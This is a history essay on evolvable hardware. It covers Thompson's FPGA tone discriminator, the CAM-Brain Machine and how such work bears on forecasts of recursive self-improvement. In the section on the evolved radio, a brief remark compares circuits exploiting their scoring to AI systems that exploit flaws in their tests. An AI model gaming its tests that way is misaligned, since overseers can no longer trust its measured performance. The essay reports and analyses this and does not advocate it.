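# Why evolvable hardware did not lead to self-improving machines, and what its record says about forecasts of recursive improvement

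## What evolvable hardware is and what was promised for it

Evolvable hardware is circuitry, or some other physical device, designed by an evolutionary algorithm, a computer program that randomly varies a set of candidate designs, scores each one, and builds the next set from those that scored best. The field began in the 1990s, when researchers started to apply these programs to chips that a user can rewire by loading a string of bits. From 1999 NASA and the US Department of Defense ran yearly workshops on it. In its notice for the 2002 conference, NASA said the aim was to "automate design and adaptation of physical reconfigurable and morphable structures", including electronic systems, antennas and robots.

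Hopes went well beyond that description. Some pioneers expected circuits more complex than any engineer could design, a few expected artificial brains, and an occasional article described future computers that would improve their own performance without human help. By 2011 two senior researchers in the field were writing that it had not delivered what was promised. Forecasts that AI systems will soon improve themselves start from a similar idea, an automatic search that works on the machinery that runs it, so the earlier attempt is worth examining in detail.

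### A chip whose circuit is a string of bits

Most of this work used a chip called a field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, which is a grid of small logic blocks with switchable wiring between them. Each block computes a simple function of its inputs, such as AND (the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1) or OR (the output is 1 if at least one input is). On an ordinary chip, the manufacturer fixes the functions and wiring permanently. On an FPGA, they are set by a string of 0s and 1s in the chip's memory, called configuration bits, so loading a different string turns the same chip into a different circuit. Some of the bits select what each block computes and others determine which blocks connect to each other, as Pauline Haddow and Andy Tyrrell explain in their chapter of Stepney and Adamatzky's *Inspired by Nature* (2018).

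A processor runs a program by repeatedly fetching an instruction from memory, decoding it and carrying it out. Sipper, Mange and Sanchez (1999) point out in *Quo Vadis Evolvable Hardware?* that a configuration string instead sets the chip's hardware directly, and the circuit then runs without this loop. They add that this freedom makes the designer's job harder.

Manufacturers did not design FPGAs for evolving circuits. Taubes, in *Evolving A Conscious Machine* (1998), describes the usual customer as a company with a new telecommunications product that probably still has bugs. An FPGA is slower than a chip with a fixed circuit, but the company can correct it by reloading it, whereas a new fixed chip would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Researchers who wanted to evolve circuits favoured Xilinx's XC6200 series. According to *Using Evolvable Hardware Techniques to Build a 75 Million Neuron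 Artificial Brain* (De Garis and Korkin, 2001), they chose it because Xilinx had published the architecture, random bit strings did not destroy the chip, and changing a few bits altered only the corresponding parts of the circuit. Xilinx then dropped the series to concentrate on a larger chip that allowed only coarser changes.

### How an evolutionary algorithm searches the bits

Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born computer scientist, first heard of FPGAs in the summer of 1992 from an electrical engineer at George Mason University in Virginia. De Garis had been working with genetic algorithms, the most common kind of evolutionary algorithm, in which each candidate is a string of symbols that acts as a chromosome. He realized that if a string of bits determines a circuit, a program can evolve the circuit by mutating the string. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex had the same idea independently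 a few years later, but he thought the idea itself was unremarkable. He told Taubes that "making it work is the tricky bit".

A single logic block with two inputs is enough to show the procedure. Four configuration bits give its output for the input pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11, in that order, so the string 0001 makes it an AND gate. Suppose an engineer wants the block to output 1 when exactly one input is 1. The algorithm starts with a population of four random strings. It loads each string into the block, tries the four input pairs and counts the correct outputs. This count is the string's fitness, and the rule for computing it is the fitness function.

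| Generation | Configuration bits | Where the string came from | Correct outputs (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0111 | random; an OR gate | 3 |
| 1 | 1110 | random; the reverse of an AND gate | 3 |
| 1 | 0011 | random; copies the first input | 2 |
| 1 | 0001 | random; an AND gate | 1 |
| 2 | 0111 | kept unchanged from generation 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0110 | crossover: first half of 0111, second half of 1110 | 4 |
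| 2 | 1111 | crossover: first half of 1110, second half of 0111 | 2 |
| 2 | 1010 | mutation: 1110 with its second bit flipped | 2 |

Selection removes the two weakest strings. Crossover cuts the two survivors in half and swaps their second halves, and mutation flips a random bit. The average fitness rises from 2.25 to 2.75, and one of the new strings happens to be the circuit the engineer wanted. The mutated string is worse than its parent, as is normal. De Garis put the share of mutations that lower the score at 99 per cent in Times Higher Education's *Cutting edge* (1999). Selection is usually less strict in practice. Thompson's program drew parents at random, favouring high scorers, and copied the single best string unchanged into the next generation.

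The toy example differs from real problems in two ways. First, its fitness function already contains the answer, since anyone who can list the four correct outputs can write down the four bits. In a real problem, the engineer knows what the circuit should do but not which circuit will do it. Second, four bits allow only sixteen strings, few enough to try them all. Thompson's best-known experiment, which evolved a circuit to distinguish two tones, used strings of 1,800 bits, and the number of possible strings of that length has 542 digits. A search can try only a tiny fraction of them, and it makes progress only if the scores of the strings it tries tend to lead towards better ones.

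### Where the testing happens, and when it stops

Researchers score candidates in one of two ways, which de Garis named extrinsic and intrinsic evolution. In extrinsic evolution, the program tests every candidate in a simulation and puts only the winner onto a chip. In intrinsic evolution, it loads every candidate onto a real chip and measures the result. A simulation includes only the effects that its programmers put in, so an evolved design may fail when built. A circuit evolved on a real chip may come to rely on the chip's temperature, stray coupling between neighbouring parts or manufacturing flaws; some of Thompson's circuits stopped working on a second chip of the same type. Haddow and Tyrrell do not count work as evolvable hardware if it presents evolved logic as a circuit diagram without a physical device or a realistic simulator behind it.

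They also distinguish evolution as a design method from evolution during use. In what they call evolvable hardware design, the search ends when the circuit is good enough, and the product is then as fixed as any other. In adaptive hardware, the search can restart after the device has entered service, because its task has changed or part of it has failed. Their example is a circuit on an FPGA that evolves to work around radiation damage. Only adaptive hardware changes itself in any sense, and it normally does so to restore a level of performance that people have specified.

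### What would make the improvement recursive

Recursive improvement requires more, because each improvement to a system must also make the system better at finding the next one. The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in 1965, when he argued that a machine more intelligent than people could design still better machines. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) treats software of this sort as one of several types that improve themselves. In ordinary automated design, a program that evolves an antenna produces a better antenna but does not get better at evolving antennas. For the process to be recursive, the product has to be used in the search, as a faster processor to run it on, a better rule for varying the candidates, or a more accurate way of scoring them.

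A closed loop is necessary for accelerating improvement but does not guarantee it. Suppose a search takes 100 hours and yields a processor that runs the same search 25 per cent faster. If each further gain of that size is no harder to find, the next takes 80 hours and the one after that 64. But if the next gain needs twice as many trials, it takes 160 hours despite the faster processor, and progress slows down.

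The Firefly machine, which Sipper and colleagues built in Lausanne, shows that hardware can run its own evolution and still not meet the definition. Firefly was a row of 56 cells, each of which switched between 0 and 1 according to an eight-bit rule that used only its own state and those of its two neighbours. The task was to evolve rules that would make the whole row flash in unison from any starting pattern. The machine carried out every step of the evolution (scoring, selection, crossover and mutation) in its own circuits, with no outside computer, and ran a thousand times faster than a simulation on a powerful workstation. But the rules it evolved only controlled the flashing and did not improve the evolutionary algorithm, which the engineers had designed.

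### Promises of very different strength

The most modest promise was that evolution would find circuits that human designers could not. De Garis (1991) argued, a year before he heard of FPGAs, that evolution could build an artificial nervous system even if its dynamics were too complicated for anyone to analyse, and foresaw circuits "grown" in special hardware called Darwin Machines. This is reasonable, because engineers keep to designs they can understand, while a search guided only by scores does not have to. Thompson told Taubes that evolution could explore ways of building things "completely beyond the scope of conventional methods". By 2000 de Garis and Korkin were writing of circuits "beyond the intellectual design limits of human electronic engineers". Thompson meant unfamiliar designs, and had a very small, very odd circuit to show for it. That circuit is no evidence for the claim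 by de Garis and Korkin, which was about complexity.

A stronger promise was that hardware would adapt by itself once in use. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had reason to want this, since nobody can repair a distant spacecraft. Fukunaga, Hayworth and Stoica (1998), in *Evolvable hardware for spacecraft autonomy*, described hardware that can "automatically self-reconfigure into configurations with the desired behavior", both to supply new functions on demand and to route work around faults. Stoica, Keymeulen and colleagues (1999) expected future missions to "perform new functions, beyond those specified at launch". Sipper and colleagues suggested that office computers might leave the factory only partly designed, finish evolving on the desktop in response to their users and the network, and repair themselves as well. The team had already demonstrated self-repair in an electronic watch whose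 spare cells took over when others failed, though people had designed the repair scheme rather than evolving it.

De Garis went furthest, predicting machines that would surpass people. The introductory line above de Garis's 1999 column in Times Higher Education described evolvable hardware as "making the building of brains superior to ours a reality", and the column ended with "godlike brains that one day may decide to exterminate us". De Garis was then preparing to use a purpose-built computer, the CAM-Brain Machine, to evolve the parts of an artificial brain for a robot kitten. De Garis and Korkin wrote that "artilects", artificial intellects far above the human level, might be 50 to 100 years away.

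They based that forecast on an extrapolation of how much computing power matter can hold. With one bit stored on each atom and extremely fast switching, they reckoned, a computer the size of an asteroid could flip 10^55 bits a second, against 10^16 for a human brain. The forecast did not depend on evolved circuits becoming better at evolving circuits, and in the brain that the two men actually planned, people were to decide the function of every module. De Garis was also much more cautious about the near future than the headlines suggest. In *Hugo de Garis*, a profile from about the same time, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel quotes him as saying that real AI "is still many decades away", because nobody yet knew what an idea is or how the brain stores a memory, and that "our present tools are too primitive". Goertzel thought the main limitation of the CAM-Brain Machine was its fitness function.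 The user had to state exactly which outputs should follow from which inputs, and a task such as learning to deal with other minds is not defined that way.

### Who expected hardware to improve itself

Writers of the period rarely said explicitly that hardware would go on to improve its own design. The clearest statement is in an April 1999 article by Sipper and colleagues in the main magazine of the American computing profession. They observed that Intel's processors had gone from 29,000 transistors in 1978 to 7.5 million in 1997 by a kind of evolution directed by engineers. They wanted to "replace the human engineer with a blind yet potentially more powerful one". Ultimately, they wrote, "computers might evolve to improve their own performance", and pass from one generation of processor to the next with no engineer involved.

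Even this claim is guarded, and it stops short of recursion, because they did not argue that a computer that had improved itself would be quicker to do so again. They also listed obstacles. A chip family that evolved from thousands of transistors to millions would have to acquire more material, and how to arrange that was "far from obvious". Natural evolution had used enormous amounts of time and space, mostly on dead ends. It had also evolved its own hierarchy of parts, from molecules to cells to organisms, whereas engineers still had to build the hierarchy into artificial systems. They thought the best course might lie between complete design and complete autonomy, with people making the initial design and the machine adapting it afterwards.

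Commentators dropped most of these reservations. *Designer chips* (Rudall, 1998) reported the news from Sussex as chips "that design themselves". In *Computers that improve themselves* (2001), the newspaper columnist Paul Gilster described a computer that redesigns itself until "it works better than ever before, and future generations may work even better". *Darwinian Design* (1999), a news page from a NASA centre, asked about a "self-improving spacecraft", although the work behind it was software that bred and compared mission plans and did not involve FPGAs.

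The link between evolvable hardware and runaway machine intelligence appears in a May 2001 thread on a futurist mailing list, originally titled "How to help create a singularity". One member, Eugene Leitl, cited the compact and surprising circuits that even primitive evolutionary algorithms had found on FPGAs. Sullivan (2001) replied with some irony about the "magical" evolved chip. Rogers (2001) objected that the real constraint on computing was the number and quality of transistors, not their arrangement, and that outside a few niches an FPGA had little advantage over an ordinary processor. This objection is central because an evolutionary algorithm on an FPGA can only rearrange what is already there.

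Researchers at Sussex, where most of the excitement originated, were more cautious. Thompson's colleague Inman Harvey told Taubes that "Evolution isn't any swift magic", since the search takes longer as the number of components and connections grows. Thompson allowed that somebody might one day evolve a conscious machine, but doubted that anyone knew how to do it, however long they had. *Promises and Challenges of Evolvable Hardware* (1999), a review by Xin Yao and Tetsuya Higuchi, is closer to what the field as a whole was saying. It described the prospect of a new way to design circuits and a new kind of adaptive hardware, along with the unsolved problems. Some of the pioneers, and people who wrote about them, were the ones who expected self-improvement.

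Haddow and Tyrrell judged the field against that 1999 review, so their verdict concerns the two more modest promises. They recall that evolution had already worked on other problems in software, and that it had seemed only a matter of time before it produced hardware to match or beat human designs. They credit the field with real successes, including in analogue electronics and antennas. But they judge that the problems it solved were still only of the size and complexity that evolutionary computation could manage 20 years earlier, and that the results "seldom compete with traditional designs". In the first version of the paper, from 2011, the figure was 15 years. The 2018 version was only lightly revised (its introduction still places the 1999 review "a little more than ten years" in the past), so the verdict is better evidence about the field in 2011 than in 2018.

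## A circuit that worked on one chip: Adrian Thompson's tone discriminator

Thompson's experiment used a test version of Xilinx's XC6216, a chip that was not yet on sale. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1996) described the experiment as the first to evolve a circuit directly on an FPGA. The circuit's single input was a square wave, a signal that switches abruptly between a low and a high voltage, at either 1 kHz (1,000 cycles a second) or 10 kHz. Its single output was supposed to stay at 5 volts for one tone and at 0 volts for the other. Thompson meant the task as a first step towards signal processing, and suggested that a similar circuit could decode data sent down a telephone line as two tones.

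The task is trivial with ordinary parts. A circuit can use a clock's regular pulse to count how long each cycle of the input lasts, or it can time the cycle with a resistor and a capacitor that charges at a known rate. Thompson provided neither a clock nor these timing components. His circuit had only 100 logic cells, each of which passes a signal on in less than five nanoseconds (billionths of a second), while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought such a circuit could not tell the tones apart.

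The XC6216 has 4,096 cells in a square grid, and Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of it. Each cell could exchange signals with its four neighbours, and 18 configuration bits per cell set what it computed and what it sent in each direction, for a total of 1,800 bits. The program began with 50 random strings. In each later generation, it kept the best string from the previous one and bred 49 new ones. The top-ranked parent had, on average, twice as many offspring as the middle-ranked one. Crossover took place 70 per cent of the time, and mutation flipped an average of 2.7 bits per string.

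### A score that rewarded small steps

To test a string, a desktop computer loaded it into the chip and played ten half-second tones, five at each frequency, in random order and without gaps. A device called an integrator added up the output voltage over each tone. If i_t is the integrator's reading for tone t, S₁ the set of 1 kHz tones and S₁₀ the set of 10 kHz tones, the fitness function was:

fitness = (1/10) × | k₁ Σ_{t∈S₁} i_t − k₂ Σ_{t∈S₁₀} i_t |

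The program added up the readings for each frequency, corrected the two totals with the constants k₁ and k₂, and took the size of the difference. A circuit scored well if its average output voltage differed greatly between the two tones. Because only the size of the difference counted, either tone could produce the high output. Thompson allowed either, reasoning that a problem with more solutions is easier to solve.

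Earlier attempts had failed with a cruder score, based only on whether the output was above or below the logic threshold, the voltage that separates a 0 from a 1. Suppose the threshold is 2.5 volts and a circuit's output averages 4.0 volts for one tone and 4.2 for the other. The circuit has begun to respond to frequency, but its output counts as a 1 both times, so it ranks no higher than a circuit that ignores its input. The integrator registers the 0.2-volt difference, so selection can build on it.

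The more sensitive score at first rewarded a useless circuit that simply copied its input to its output. A square wave is high half the time at any frequency, so this circuit should have averaged the same voltage for both tones and scored zero. But the integration was slightly sensitive to frequency, so when k₁ and k₂ were equal, copying received a small score. The search got stuck there because no small change to a copying circuit scored higher. Thompson measured the effect and set k₁ to 1/30,730.746 and k₂ to 1/30,527.973, so that copying scored zero. The constants differ by less than 0.7 per cent, which means the copying circuit's score had been only about a third of one per cent of a perfect one.

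### The run and what it cost

No circuit in the first generation could do the task. The highest-scoring one produced a constant 5 volts, and its score was due to noise. Thompson watched the best circuit's output on an oscilloscope as the run went on.

| Generation | Output for the 1 kHz tone | Output for the 10 kHz tone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | constant 5 volts | constant 5 volts |
| 220 | roughly a copy of the input | roughly a copy of the input |
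| 650 | high, with occasional dips | roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,100 | almost steadily high | roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,400 | mostly high, with irregular waves | mostly low, with irregular waves |
| 2,800 | low | high, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | low, apart from rare spikes | high, apart from rare spikes |
| 4,100 | steadily low | steadily high |

The circuit lost a tidy partial solution at around generation 1,400 and later reversed which tone produced the high output. Thompson continued the run to generation 5,000 and saw no further change.

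Two random strings of 1,800 bits differ in about 900 places, but Thompson's 50 strings had become much more similar before the scores began to rise. Most of the progress therefore came from small changes to a single family of circuits, whereas genetic algorithms are usually pictured as combining good parts from very different candidates through crossover. Thompson's Sussex colleague Inman Harvey had developed a theory of evolution in populations of similar candidates, and Thompson had used it to choose the mutation rate.

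Testing 50 candidates in each of 5,000 generations required 250,000 tests, which would take about 14.5 days at five seconds each. Thompson reported that the whole experiment took two to three weeks. Saving data for later analysis took a small part of that time, and selection, crossover, mutation and loading the chip took almost none. A faster computer would have made hardly any difference because the tones had to play in real time.

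Thompson pointed out that audio tones are slow for electronics and that circuits for faster signals would need much shorter tests. He did not know whether shorter tests would have worked for the tone discriminator. If a test is too brief, noise hides the small improvements that selection depends on. The run took none of Thompson's own time, and he worked on another project while it went on. But finding a score that worked had required failed experiments and careful measurement, and he wrote that developing the evaluation "can also be a non-trivial task".

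### Cells with no connection to the output

A logic cell is a group of transistors with very high amplification, so its output normally swings all the way to 0 or 1. Digital designers give cells time to settle before their inputs change again, usually by letting signals advance only when a clock ticks. Thompson imposed no such rule, and evolution produced an analogue circuit made from digital parts. It was full of feedback loops between cells, and its output during the run showed voltages and waveforms that a digital designer would consider absurd.

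To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first traced the wiring back from the output. Only about half of the cells and wires had any path to it. A program then picked cells at random, fixed each one's output at 0 or 1, repeated the test and released the cell if the score fell. In the end, 32 cells could not be fixed without lowering the score. Several of these had no wired path to the output. Fixing one of them degraded the circuit badly, even though no other cell used its output. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

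Later tests at Sussex explained part of this. When the researchers fed the circuit single pulses, its feedback loops settled within about 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, and they could detect no activity until the input fell again. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the fall, the output correctly showed whether the pulse had lasted 500 microseconds, as in the slow tone, or 50, as in the fast one. Something in the chip had kept a trace of the pulse's length while no cell was switching. The researchers guessed that a stray capacitance was slowly charging or discharging, but could not confirm it. They worked out how loops of oscillating cells amplified the trace into a steady output. This amplification depended on precise delays in a few connections, and the unwired cells affected those delays because they lay on or next to the connections.

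Neither a digital simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate chips ever reproduced its behaviour. The first circuit in the run to respond to frequency had the same logic diagram as its immediate predecessor, which did not respond. They differed in details such as where a cell took an input that it did not use. A conventional circuit diagram would therefore have left out what made the design work.

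Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999) argued more generally in *Explorations in design space* that evolution can explore circuits that conventional methods never consider, and may find better designs among them. The tone discriminator is stronger evidence for the first claim than for the second. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that the circuit used much less silicon than a human designer would need for the same task, but he admitted that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers", and he did not test it against a rival design. The comparison also depends on banning clocks, a restriction few engineers would have reason to accept.

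A second case from Sussex involved signals from outside the circuit. *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (Layzell, 1998) describes a board built for such experiments because researchers could not choose the basic components of a commercial FPGA and could reach only a small part of it with test equipment. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes one experiment in which researchers tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular wave. Evolution instead produced a radio receiver, which picked up a signal from nearby computer equipment and amplified it. The score measured only the output, so a received wave counted as much as a generated one.

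The researchers had never specified that a circuit could use radio waves. As with the tone discriminator, a circuit could score well by relying on something that would be missing in actual use. AI systems that exploit flaws in their tests raise a similar problem.

### Heat, cold and another corner of the chip

During the run, the tone discriminator's chip stayed within about 5 degrees of 31 °C, and the finished circuit worked perfectly over that ten-degree range. It also worked with tones that had not been used during the run. At 31 °C, its output was steadily high for any tone above 4.5 kHz and steadily low for any tone below 1.6 kHz. Thompson then heated the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. Both changes shifted the frequencies at which the output switched. When the chip was hot, the output for the 10 kHz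 tone occasionally dropped to 0 volts for a moment, and when it was cold, the output for the 1 kHz tone briefly jumped to 5 volts. This would be expected of a circuit without a clock, because its timing depends on electrical properties that vary with temperature.

Next, Thompson loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The best string's score fell by about 7 per cent, while another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score, so the two regions differed enough to change which circuit was best. After 100 more generations the population had recovered completely. The same thing happened when he moved the new population back to the original corner.

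At five seconds a test, 100 generations take about seven hours, roughly 2 per cent of the original run, so adapting a solution was much faster than finding it. But seven hours of evolution for every unit would be a serious expense for a product, and moving a circuit within a chip may be easier than moving it to another chip. The circuit did perform worse on a second chip of the same model.

### Evolving for several chips at once

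Thompson ended with a plan to deal with this by testing every candidate on about ten chips from different production batches, held at different temperatures by electric heat pumps and run at a range of supply voltages. A circuit would score well only if it worked on all of them, so selection would no longer favor circuits that relied on one chip. The chips could run in parallel, so each test would still take five seconds, and the added cost would be for the extra chips and temperature control. Running the ten tests one after another would have stretched the 14.5 days of testing to about 145.

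The parallel version's ten chips were still only a sample of the conditions a product would face, and Thompson acknowledged that no experiment could cover every combination. It was also unclear how many more generations the search would need once it could no longer use the quirks of a particular chip. Thompson hoped that general solutions could be made easier to find than specialized ones.

He developed the idea in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998) and returned to it with Layzell in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000). The apparatus, which he named the Evolvatron, exposed circuits to a range of controlled conditions while they evolved. A later project applied the principle to a different kind of chip, an array of individual transistors, and evolved circuits that worked in several areas of it.

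*Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) reports that most researchers now evolve circuits in simulation instead of on a physical chip, as Thompson did, because manufacturers need designs that they can reproduce on any device. Simulation gives up the main attraction of Thompson's method, which was that evolution could freely use the chip's own physics.

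### The experiment on modern chips

Whitley and colleagues wanted to revive evolution on real FPGAs. They argue that this line of research stopped because the XC6200 chips became unavailable, not because it had reached a dead end. They replaced the XC6200 with the Lattice iCE40, a cheap modern FPGA whose configuration format other engineers had reverse-engineered. They used 96 of its logic blocks, close to Thompson's 100 cells. Each block has 864 configuration bits, or about 83,000 in all, which they considered far too many to search. They therefore let evolution change only which neighbours each block received signals from, how it took in those signals and which logic function it applied.

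They first checked how much supposedly identical chips differ. They designed a simple oscillator by hand, a loop through all 96 blocks, and loaded it into four chips at room temperature. It ran at 9.37, 9.50, 9.54 and 9.91 million cycles a second, so the fastest chip was almost 6 per cent faster than the slowest. Chips vary in this way whether a person or a program designs the circuit. A clock normally hides the variation, but it can affect the behaviour of an evolved circuit that has no clock.

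They then repeated an earlier, easier experiment of Thompson's, evolving an oscillator with a chosen frequency. The fitness was 1/|f − n|, where f was the target frequency and n was the number of pulses counted in one second. In 100 generations the best circuit reached the top score of 1, meaning the count was one pulse away from the target. But when the researchers kept measuring, the frequency strayed from the target by as much as 100 cycles a second, so the top score may have been partly luck. They suggest that one possible reason for the instability is that a one-second test was too short to require a stable frequency.

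Whitley and colleagues loaded the circuit into three other chips of the same model. On two it produced no output, and on the third it ran at a completely different frequency, about 30,000 cycles a second. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency greatly until the output fell to zero. After being refrigerated at 7 °C, the chip gave no output for several minutes, until it had warmed up. The circuit worked again at its usual temperature. These failures were much worse than the 7 per cent loss that Thompson saw, although the task, the chip and the distance moved all differed.

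Dependence on a single chip also slows the search. Dividing 250,000 tests among many chips would speed it up, but only if a circuit scored the same on every chip. Whitley and colleagues could not divide the work for this reason. (Thompson's plan for ten chips did not have this problem because every circuit would be tested on every chip, which could make the circuits more robust but could not make the search faster.) The biggest delay for Whitley and colleagues was the 3.5 seconds needed to load each candidate. They describe this as similar to Thompson's experience, but Thompson described loading time as negligible. At 3.5 seconds each, 250,000 loadings would take about ten days, not counting the tests themselves. The recommended runs for the project's free software, *BitstreamEvolution*, are 10 to 50 circuits for 50 to 500 generations, which is at most a tenth of the number that Thompson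 tested.

Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan of Leipzig University, in *Reduction of Bitstream Size for Low-Cost iCE40 FPGAs* (2022), removed redundant data from the configuration files, which cut their size and loading time by up to 79 per cent. This saved more than 11 hours in an experiment with 250,000 loadings.

The group also evolved a tone discriminator on an iCE40. This shows that Thompson's result did not depend on the XC6216, although the task was still the one from 1996. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports loading over 130 times more configurations per second than previous approaches. Compared with 3.5 seconds a load, that would cut ten days of loading to less than two hours. Faster loading does not shorten the tones, so 250,000 tests with Thompson's five seconds of sound would still take two weeks on one chip.

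## An artificial brain to be evolved in hardware: the CAM-Brain Machine

Thompson needed about two weeks of tests on his chip to produce one small circuit. Hugo de Garis wanted to connect tens of thousands of circuits, each with its own job, into an artificial brain, so he needed a far faster search. The idea grew out of Lizzy, a four-legged creature he had simulated on a Macintosh. Each of Lizzy's behaviours, such as turning left or pecking at food, came from a separate evolved neural network, a set of simple units that pass signals to one another roughly as brain cells do. In *"CAM-Brain" ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, de Garis (1996) recalled that virtually every network he tried to evolve had succeeded. But each new network slowed the simulation, and de Garis and Korkin put the practical limit at about a dozen networks.

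In 1993 de Garis began an eight-year project at ATR, a telecommunications research institute near Kyoto, to build such a brain in hardware. The main tool was the CAM-Brain Machine, which the engineer Michael Korkin and his firm Genobyte, of Boulder, Colorado, built from de Garis's ideas. CAM stands for cellular automata machine. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at each tick of a clock, each according to its own state and its neighbours' states. The Firefly machine's row of 56 cells was a simple cellular automaton.

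The CAM-Brain Machine had 72 Xilinx XC6264 chips, from the same family as Thompson's. Each chip held a block of 192 cells, and the blocks together formed a cube of 24 by 24 by 24 cells, or 13,824 in all. The cube held one neural network at a time, which the designers called a module. After evolving a module, the machine would store it in memory and start on the next. To run the finished brain, it would load the modules into the cube one after another, run each briefly and save its output as input for others. In *CoDi Technique*, Buller, Chodakowski and colleagues (1999) gave the capacity as 64,640 modules, each advancing by almost 150 clock ticks a second.

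### How a module grew

A module's genome was a string of 91,008 bits, about 50 times as long as Thompson's. It gave instructions for growing the network rather than describing the finished network directly, and de Garis and Korkin explain the process as follows. The cube had 1,152 positions where a neuron could sit, and one bit for each determined whether a neuron was there. At the first tick, each neuron read a bit on each of its six faces. A 1 turned the neighbouring cell into the start of an axon, a branch that carries signals away from the neuron, and a 0 turned it into the start of a dendrite, which brings signals in. At each later tick, blank cells next to a branch read the bit on the face that touched them. If it was 1, the cell joined the branch and recorded which neighbour it had grown from. After several hundred ticks, the branches had no room left to grow.

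The network then began to carry one-bit signals. A signal travelled along an axon until the axon met a dendrite, then crossed over and followed the dendrite to its neuron. There it added 1 to a counter or subtracted 1, depending on another bit of the genome. When the counter exceeded a threshold, usually 2, the neuron reset it to zero and sent out a signal of its own. The genome therefore needed six growth bits for each of the 13,824 cells, plus seven bits for each possible neuron, one for whether it was present and six for the sign, plus or minus, of each of its faces.

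De Garis had first tried richer, eight-bit signals. That version needed more than 60,000 hand-written rules in three dimensions, far too many to build into the chips, so the CAM-Brain Machine used one-bit signals to run at hardware speed. In *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains* (2000), a report written in December 1998, De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara conceded that this simplification might have reduced what the modules could evolve to do.

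### How the machine scored a module

For each module, a person supplied the input signals and a target output. The machine grew the network, ran it for up to 1,000 ticks and converted its output from a string of 0s and 1s to a curve, which describes the movement of a leg better. Each 1 added a short pulse of fixed shape to the curve, and the machine summed pulses where they overlapped. For example, with a simplified pulse of heights 1, 4, 9, 5 and −2, two 1s in a row produce the curve 1, 5, 13, 14, 3, −2. The machine then added up the absolute differences between the output curve and the target curve, and modules with a smaller total ranked higher.

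A full run could involve 60,000 candidates. At 13,824 cells and 1,000 ticks each, that is 829 billion cell updates. The CAM-8, a special-purpose computer from MIT that the group had used before, made 200 million updates a second and took 69 minutes. At 130 billion a second, the CAM-Brain Machine would take a little over six seconds. The advertised figure of about one second fits a smaller run of 10,000 candidates. *Early experiments on the CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)* (De Garis, De Penning and colleagues, 2001) gives the time for runs of that size on the real machine as a few seconds.

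The group first tested the design in software. One module had to output five alternating blocks of 0s and 1s over 110 ticks, and the best result had only six wrong bits. Another learned to output a 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was active, which is the function used in the worked example at the start of this history. It scored 240 out of 256 after about 20 generations, and lost most of the other 16 points because signals take time to cross the cube.

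Buller and colleagues scored their modules by the average share of correct output bits. With n tests, K output points, outputs L bits long and H_ik wrong bits at point k in test i, the formula was:

quality = (1/n) × Σ_i [ 1 − (1/K) × Σ_k H_ik / L ]

One of these modules was a memory unit meant to switch on after four consecutive 1s at one input and off after four at another. It scored a perfect 1.0 on 32 examples that were not used to evolve it. Buller and colleagues then found that three 1s also switched it, and that two almost did. They called this an interesting property, but it could equally be a fault if the rest of the brain relied on the unit to ignore shorter signals. The perfect score on the 32 examples had given no sign of this behaviour.

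The line-motion detector, which de Garis and colleagues considered a significant result, has a similar weakness. They named it after David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who had found cells in the cat's brain that respond to lines moving at particular angles and speeds. The evolved module output 35 more 1s for a line moving down a grid than for random dots. But the test included no lines that stood still or moved in another direction, so the module may have been responding only to orderly rows.

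De Garis and Korkin found another limit with longer targets. They showed an evolved curve that followed its target fairly well, but only for a limited time, and called this limit the module's "evolvable capacity". They planned to get round it by chaining modules, each producing one slice of a longer signal. In a full brain running at almost 150 ticks a second, a pattern of 110 ticks would last about three-quarters of a second, so a kitten that did anything long and unrepetitive would use up modules quickly.

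### From a billion neurons to 75 million

De Garis (1995), in *The Evolutionary Engineering of a Billion Neuron Artificial Brain by 2001*, thought that networks of a thousand neurons might be feasible within a year or so and networks of a million within five years. He planned to reach a billion by the end of the project, with the help of nanoscale electronics. In the 1996 paper, he named processor speed as the bottleneck and expected the breakthrough within a year, or a few years at the latest.

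The machine ran late. In *de Garis*, Leitl (1997) passed on the news in January that the contract was signed and that the machine should be ready by that summer. Later that year, de Garis gave a new date in *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, the abstract of a talk at George Mason University. The machine, the robot kitten and the design of a 10,000-module brain were now due by the end of 1997. The group planned to evolve the modules in 1998 and still scheduled the billion neurons for 2001.

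These figures are inconsistent. The abstract gives about 100 neurons per module, so the kitten's brain would have had about a million neurons, and a billion would have required ten million modules. De Garis did propose ten million modules in the same abstract, but for a Japanese national project that would occupy 2,000 engineers from 2000 to 2005.

By December 1998 the figure had fallen to 40 million neurons, in 32,768 larger modules, although de Garis and colleagues maintained that a billion was "still reachable if we really want". The following month Bashor (1999), in *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware*, reported that the kitten should be running around within a couple of years. De Garis said he would have succeeded if it could amuse an average person for half an hour. In November 1999 Buller and colleagues gave a new capacity of 64,640 modules, or 74,465,280 neurons.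 Research on the machine began that December. In 2000 de Garis and Korkin rounded the neuron count to 75 million and again expected the kitten in about two years.

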